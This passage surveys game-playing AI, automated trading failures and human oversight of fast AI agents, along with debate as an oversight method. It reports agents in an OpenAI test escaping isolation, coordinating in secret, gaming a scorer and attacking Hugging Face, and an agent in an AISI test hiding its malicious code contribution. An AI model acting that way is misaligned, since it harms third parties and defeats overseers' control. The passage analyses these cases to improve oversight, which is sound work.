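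The chain of reasoning seems to serve partly the same purpose for a language model as tree search does for a chess engine. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra does badly on chess puzzles when it has to answer without reasoning first. But the content of the reasoning is closer to a person's thinking than to Deep Blue's search. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes its Gemini 3 models reasoning about pawn structure, king safety and piece mobility.

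Queen shows what happens when researchers put AlphaZero's loop back. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to the neural network of Leela Chess Zero and trained it in rounds:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position after each of those moves, going deeper if it recommends a mistake there.
3. A second language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position, saying why one move is best.
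4. Training teaches Queen to write the merged explanation without the intermediate steps.

Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1,782 to 2,697, though one round lowered it. The method is close to minimax in prose, but it relied heavily on existing chess programs. Stockfish identified the mistakes and filtered the training data, and Leela's network had already learned chess through self-play. Queen's moves also improved more than its explanations. It chose better moves than Sol but described chess ideas less accurately, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against Sol's 3.61. Sol was the judge, so the true gap may be smaller.

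### One line of development or several?

The case for a single line of research from game-playing programs to reasoning models rests partly on the people involved. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning. Brown had earlier built poker programs that searched during play. The Stanford slides also move from poker and Go to the question of whether language models have a general way to use more computation while answering. DeepSeek's researchers tried AlphaZero's method before settling on a simpler one. On this reading, o1 and R1 rely on the same central discovery, that a program can make better decisions by using more computation both in training and in use, but without the machinery that suited only board games.

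On the other reading, language models developed separately and borrowed a few ideas late. Their knowledge comes from human text. Researchers first got chains of reasoning by prompting ordinary language models, without a game program or any reinforcement learning on right answers. A written chain that breaks a problem into smaller goals resembles a trace from the General Problem Solver at least as much as it resembles AlphaGo's search tree.

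The second reading explains more of what these systems can do. AlphaGo Zero could start with random weights because every game of Go has a winner, even when both sides play nonsense. A language model with random weights would write gibberish and almost never answer an exam question correctly, so it would have nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning could improve R1-Zero only because training on text had already taught it to answer some questions correctly. The first reading still describes that later stage well, when training on checked answers taught models to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning.

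Explicit search has also returned, in programs that a general model can write for itself. In a separate ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. In other games it wrote search algorithms and planners. This worked because the games are deterministic, so once Astra had inferred the rules, its programs could calculate where each move would lead, as Shannon's could in chess.

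## 2010 to 2026: what speed does to human oversight

Programs that trade shares don't have to wait for an opponent to move, as Samuel's checkers program did. Fifty years after Wiener's article, stock markets provided a costly test of his worry that machines might act before anyone could correct them.

### Two trading failures

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, blames bad economic news from Europe and adds that sellers were having trouble finding buyers. At 2:32 pm the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* values them at about $4.1 billion. The firm let a program set the pace, and according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume,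 regardless of price or time.

That rule makes sense if high volume means many willing buyers, but fast trading programs had begun passing the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, Waddell & Reed's program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the other programs then pushed the volume to 100,000 by trading among themselves, Waddell & Reed's program would sell 9,000, even though nobody wanted to own more contracts.

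CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the regulators' report on the crash, times it to the second. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover. Some shares were still trading at a penny and others at $100,000, but most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm.

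On 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm, kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they had been filled. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 for customers. The SEC, which regulates US share trading, put the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

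Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff knew something was wrong but not what. They suspected the new software and removed it from the servers where it was working properly, which made the fault worse.

In the flash crash, people did not have time to notice the problem, understand it and act in the crucial seconds. Staff at Knight had 45 minutes, but they spent much of that time trying to understand the fault, and their first attempted fix was wrong.

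### The halts that regulators added

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. A stricter rule began replacing it in April 2013. The new rule forbids trades more than a set distance from a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

Regulators also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. The old rule required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, so it did not halt trading on 6 May, when the index fell about 9%. Since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. This rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

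A halt triggered by prices is a poor defence against a failure like Knight's, because the firm's router spread its orders over more than 150 stocks. Another SEC rule, adopted in November 2010, addresses such failures more directly by requiring firms to check orders automatically before sending them to the market. Knight didn't have adequate controls, and the SEC charged it with breaking this rule.

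These halts work like the automatic brake that Wiener's driver needed. They suit markets unusually well because an exchange can stop trading without anything collapsing and can later cancel some of the worst trades.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and use flaws in software. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, and many broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

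*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The great majority of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

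Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), runs from 9 July to 13 July, or about 108 hours, an average of one action every 22 seconds. A person could read a single stream of actions at that rate, so the agents' speed at each step was not the main obstacle to stopping them. People needed far longer to understand what the actions meant together.

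OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give the dates of the warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
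| 5 July | An alert followed a service outage | OpenAI took the damaged service offline, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the intrusion on 20 July |

The agents had set up a new message board by 8 July and used it for 11 days before OpenAI began to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act matters more for the argument about speed, because on 27 June somebody had noticed the activity, traced it to its source and had time to stop it, but didn't judge it serious enough to do so.

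Part of the cause was a badly chosen test. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agents developed a general way to cheat within four hours. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

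### Why the investigators needed AI

A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would need almost 15 working weeks to go through them. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which were much longer, many of them millions of tokens. If each transcript had one million tokens and a token averaged half a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 20 working years to read them all, but the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

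They therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they also missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sometimes they adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, they failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious.

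Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they acknowledge that other errors probably remain and they can't rule out deliberate deception by the model. They think a human researcher with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but no human could have done the work in the time available. Their totals are more trustworthy than their account of what the agents were trying to do, because counting messages requires less judgement than interpreting them.

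Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar problem for defenders. An AI system sorting security data helped detect the intrusion, and other AI agents reconstructed it in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

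Accounts of the agents' motive still differ. Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. A complete log of the agents' actions would not show which explanation is right, since both fit much of the same behaviour.

### The maintainer who refused the code

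On 28 July, while OpenAI was still investigating, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unauthorised behaviour in one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, as it does when measuring what a malicious user could do with a model. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Cyber Daily reports that there were 19 such actions in total and that an investigation began within an hour of the discovery.

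One agent offered malicious code to a software project. When somebody challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The project's human maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code. Scientific American reports that general network monitoring had detected the activity, and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

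The maintainer had an advantage over OpenAI's responders because the code couldn't enter the project until a person accepted it, so the agent gained nothing by working fast. The refusal was one decision about one contribution, so it doesn't show how well maintainers in general would resist such attempts. A maintainer who receives hundreds of contributions a week has much less time for each.

### When the work arrives faster than people can check it

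A machine can overload its supervisors without doing anything wrong. Suppose a programmer reviews 20 changes in an eight-hour day, spending 24 minutes on each. If AI agents write 50 changes a day, the backlog grows by 30 every day. To keep up, the programmer has to cut each review to less than ten minutes, hire help or let some changes through unread.

Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is a much larger example. Its creator, Sumner, had AI agents translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that 64 copies of Claude rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. A person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about eight months to read that much code once.

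Other copies of the model did most of the first round of checking. Each change had to pass two reviews designed to find faults, but the whole program still failed to compile at first. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, reported about 1,600 errors, and Claude took about 12 more hours to fix them. The agents had worked without the compiler because it was slow, so the reviews may still have been useful, but the errors show that two reviews by similar models can't replace a different kind of check.

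A port is also easier to check than a new program, because people can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results without reading every line. The two may still differ on inputs nobody has tried. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account deserves the same caution as any company's report on its own product.

The bottleneck in mathematics is expert attention. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. One expert spending a week on each would need about 14 years to check them all. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

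| Work | What machines checked | What was left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Faults in each change, then compiler errors | Whether the tests covered what users rely on |
| Manuscripts with Lean proofs | Every step of the proof | The statement and its definitions |
| Manuscripts without Lean proofs | Nothing with a comparable guarantee | The whole argument |

### Slow the system down or stop it

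After the incident, OpenAI told responders to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Previously, staff who were unsure could leave a suspicious run going until they had a reason to stop it, as they did on 27 June.

A thirty-minute limit would have been short enough for the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents took about 80 recorded actions in that time. At Knight Capital it would have allowed a loss of about $300 million, and in the flash crash it would have been useless. A time limit has to suit the speed of the system. For the fastest systems, people have to set the limit beforehand and let a machine enforce it. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

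Stopping a system also becomes harder once its effects have spread. OpenAI had to disable 311 shared storage areas and remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more copy. Hugging Face also had to replace stolen credentials, because switching off the agents wouldn't have made those credentials safe again.

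Some systems are dangerous to stop. A halted market can reopen the next morning, but an aircraft in flight has to land before it can be shut down safely. Designers of such systems must plan a safe fallback state in advance.

### Approve only the actions that matter

When an agent takes thousands of actions, a person can't practically approve each one. Approving 17,600 actions at one minute each would take more than seven weeks of full-time work. If only 1% required approval, it would take about three hours.

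Choosing the 1% is the weak point, because actions that look harmless separately can do serious damage together. The Hugging Face intrusion consisted largely of such combinations. A filter that judges one action at a time may never find the one worth asking about. It works better to guard a few boundaries that the agent must cross whatever its plan, such as payments, publishing, access to outside systems and changes to its own permissions. The maintainer's project had such a boundary.

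People also get used to approving requests. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of its safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But someone who dismisses 19 useless warnings may well dismiss an important twentieth. In that case, asking for fewer approvals is safer than asking for more.

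An approval is also worthless if it comes from a party with no authority to give it. In OpenAI's incident, one agent paused over whether an attack was authorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A system therefore needs to verify that an approval came from a person entitled to give it.

### Check results instead of steps

Chess tablebases and Lean proofs let people trust a result without following how a machine reached it. Checking results saves so much labour that people may be tempted to rely on it everywhere.

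ExploitGym shows the danger of judging agents only by their results. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data that would prove it had broken into a practice target. OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the agent had the right data. Agents had worked out how to produce it without solving the task, so the check could not distinguish cheating from an honest solution. OpenAI also couldn't tell from a correct result what else the agents had done along the way.

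Checking only the result is therefore safe if the check covers everything people care about in the result and the search itself cannot do harm. A proof search on an isolated computer can meet both conditions. An agent with internet access may return a perfect answer but do damage while finding it, so somebody has to monitor its actions as well as check its answer.

### Use machines to help people judge

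If there is too much for people to read, other machines can read some of it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour, and a new kind of misconduct would be a harder test of the monitor.

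A person who relies on a machine's summary also has to decide whether to trust it. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game to help with this, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that the best strategy is to tell the truth and expose the other side's mistakes.

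Suppose a shop has 1,024 receipts. Debater A says they add up to $50,000 and Debater B says $49,900. The judge doesn't have time to add them up, so the debate goes as follows:

1. A splits the receipts into two halves and states a total for each. The judge checks that the two totals add up to $50,000.
2. B picks a half whose total it disputes and gives its own figure.
3. A splits that half in the same way, and they continue.
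4. After ten rounds, a single receipt is left. The judge reads it.

If A's total is false, at least one half must also have a false total, and B can follow the error down to a false receipt. If A tells the truth at every step, B ends up disputing a receipt that proves A right. The judge checks ten additions and one receipt instead of 1,024 receipts.

The possible disputes form a tree with 1,024 leaves, and the debate follows one path through it. One path can be enough to judge the whole tree because each side steers the debate towards its opponent's weakest point, as in minimax. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a weak player may not understand a move but can see who won once two experts have finished the game.

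Without a debate, a judge with limited time can verify an expert's claim if it has a short proof. In theory, with two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle a much wider class of questions, which computer scientists call PSPACE. This class includes who wins many board games on boards of any size, provided that the games don't last too long. Mathematicians generally believe that many questions in this class have no short proof.

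### What debate assumes and what experiments have found

The receipts example makes debate look easier than it usually is. Both debaters could add up any pile of receipts, and the judge could read the last one without error. In a dispute about economic policy or a complex program, the final point may still require judgement, and a persuasive debater may win with a false claim.

Another difficulty is an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a dishonest debater offers a proof with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. If it picks one step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. *Debate Update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls these obfuscated arguments and describes them as a serious obstacle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and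 Piliouras, 2025) proposes a modified game and proves that it avoids the problem under certain conditions, including that the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in probability.

Debaters trained from the same model may also share blind spots, as copies of KataGo did in self-play.

In a simple first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit was in a picture by revealing a few pixels to a judge, itself a small neural network. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

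*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate questions about a long story that the judges could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% with a debate and 48% without. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which supports the hope that truth has an advantage in debate.

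But the debaters' only advantage here was a text that they could quote from and the judges did not have. Supervising a machine that reasons better than you do is a different problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with judges answering unaided, debate helped when the debaters had extra text, but the results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic.

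Debate also takes time. It can reduce months of checking to an hour, which is useful for judging a research result or deciding whether to release a model. It can't help a person respond within seconds, although a company could use debates to train or test a system before letting it make decisions that quickly.

### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or assess applicants for credit, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice.

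Companies don't yet have to comply. The duty was set to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

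Article 14 covers much of what Michie wanted, including the ability to disregard a machine's answer. It requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, but doesn't set a minimum time for thinking or a maximum number of decisions per supervisor. A company could give a supervisor a clear display and a stop button, then assign 500 decisions an hour. That would be hard to defend as effective oversight, but regulators and courts have not yet said what the limit is.

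The duty probably wouldn't have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype. European rules for automated trading are more specific about speed. They require firms to have automatic limits on their orders and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

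### Do laboratories and institutions slow machines down enough?

Much important work happens outside computers. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials have to follow patients for months or years, and factories need steel, permits and workers. So perhaps people will always have time to supervise, however fast machines compute.

The objection is strong where physical work takes up most of a project. If thinking takes a share p of the total time and a machine does that part s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

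1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and thinking accounts for 20% of that. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the total to about eight years. If thinking accounts for 95% of a project, the same machine finishes it about 20 times faster. Software and mathematics are often closer to the second case, which is why porting half a million lines of code could take 11 days.

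Harm can also bypass the slow physical steps that the objection relies on. Waddell & Reed's program and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no laboratory. They acted through markets and networks that people had deliberately made fast by removing most physical delays. A machine can also take a second to make a bad decision whose effects take years to appear, and by then people may have built a factory that depends on it.

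A slow stage can also become overloaded. If a laboratory can test ten compounds a month and a machine proposes ten thousand, somebody has to choose which to test, and a machine will probably do most of the choosing. The experiments still provide a real check on the ten compounds tested, but people have less influence over which ten those are.

Institutions are the least reliable source of delay, because they slow the supervisors down too. A message has to reach the right manager, who may be asleep or have seen many false alarms. The intrusion at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI had more than six weeks between its first observations in late May and the break-in, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand what their colleagues had seen.
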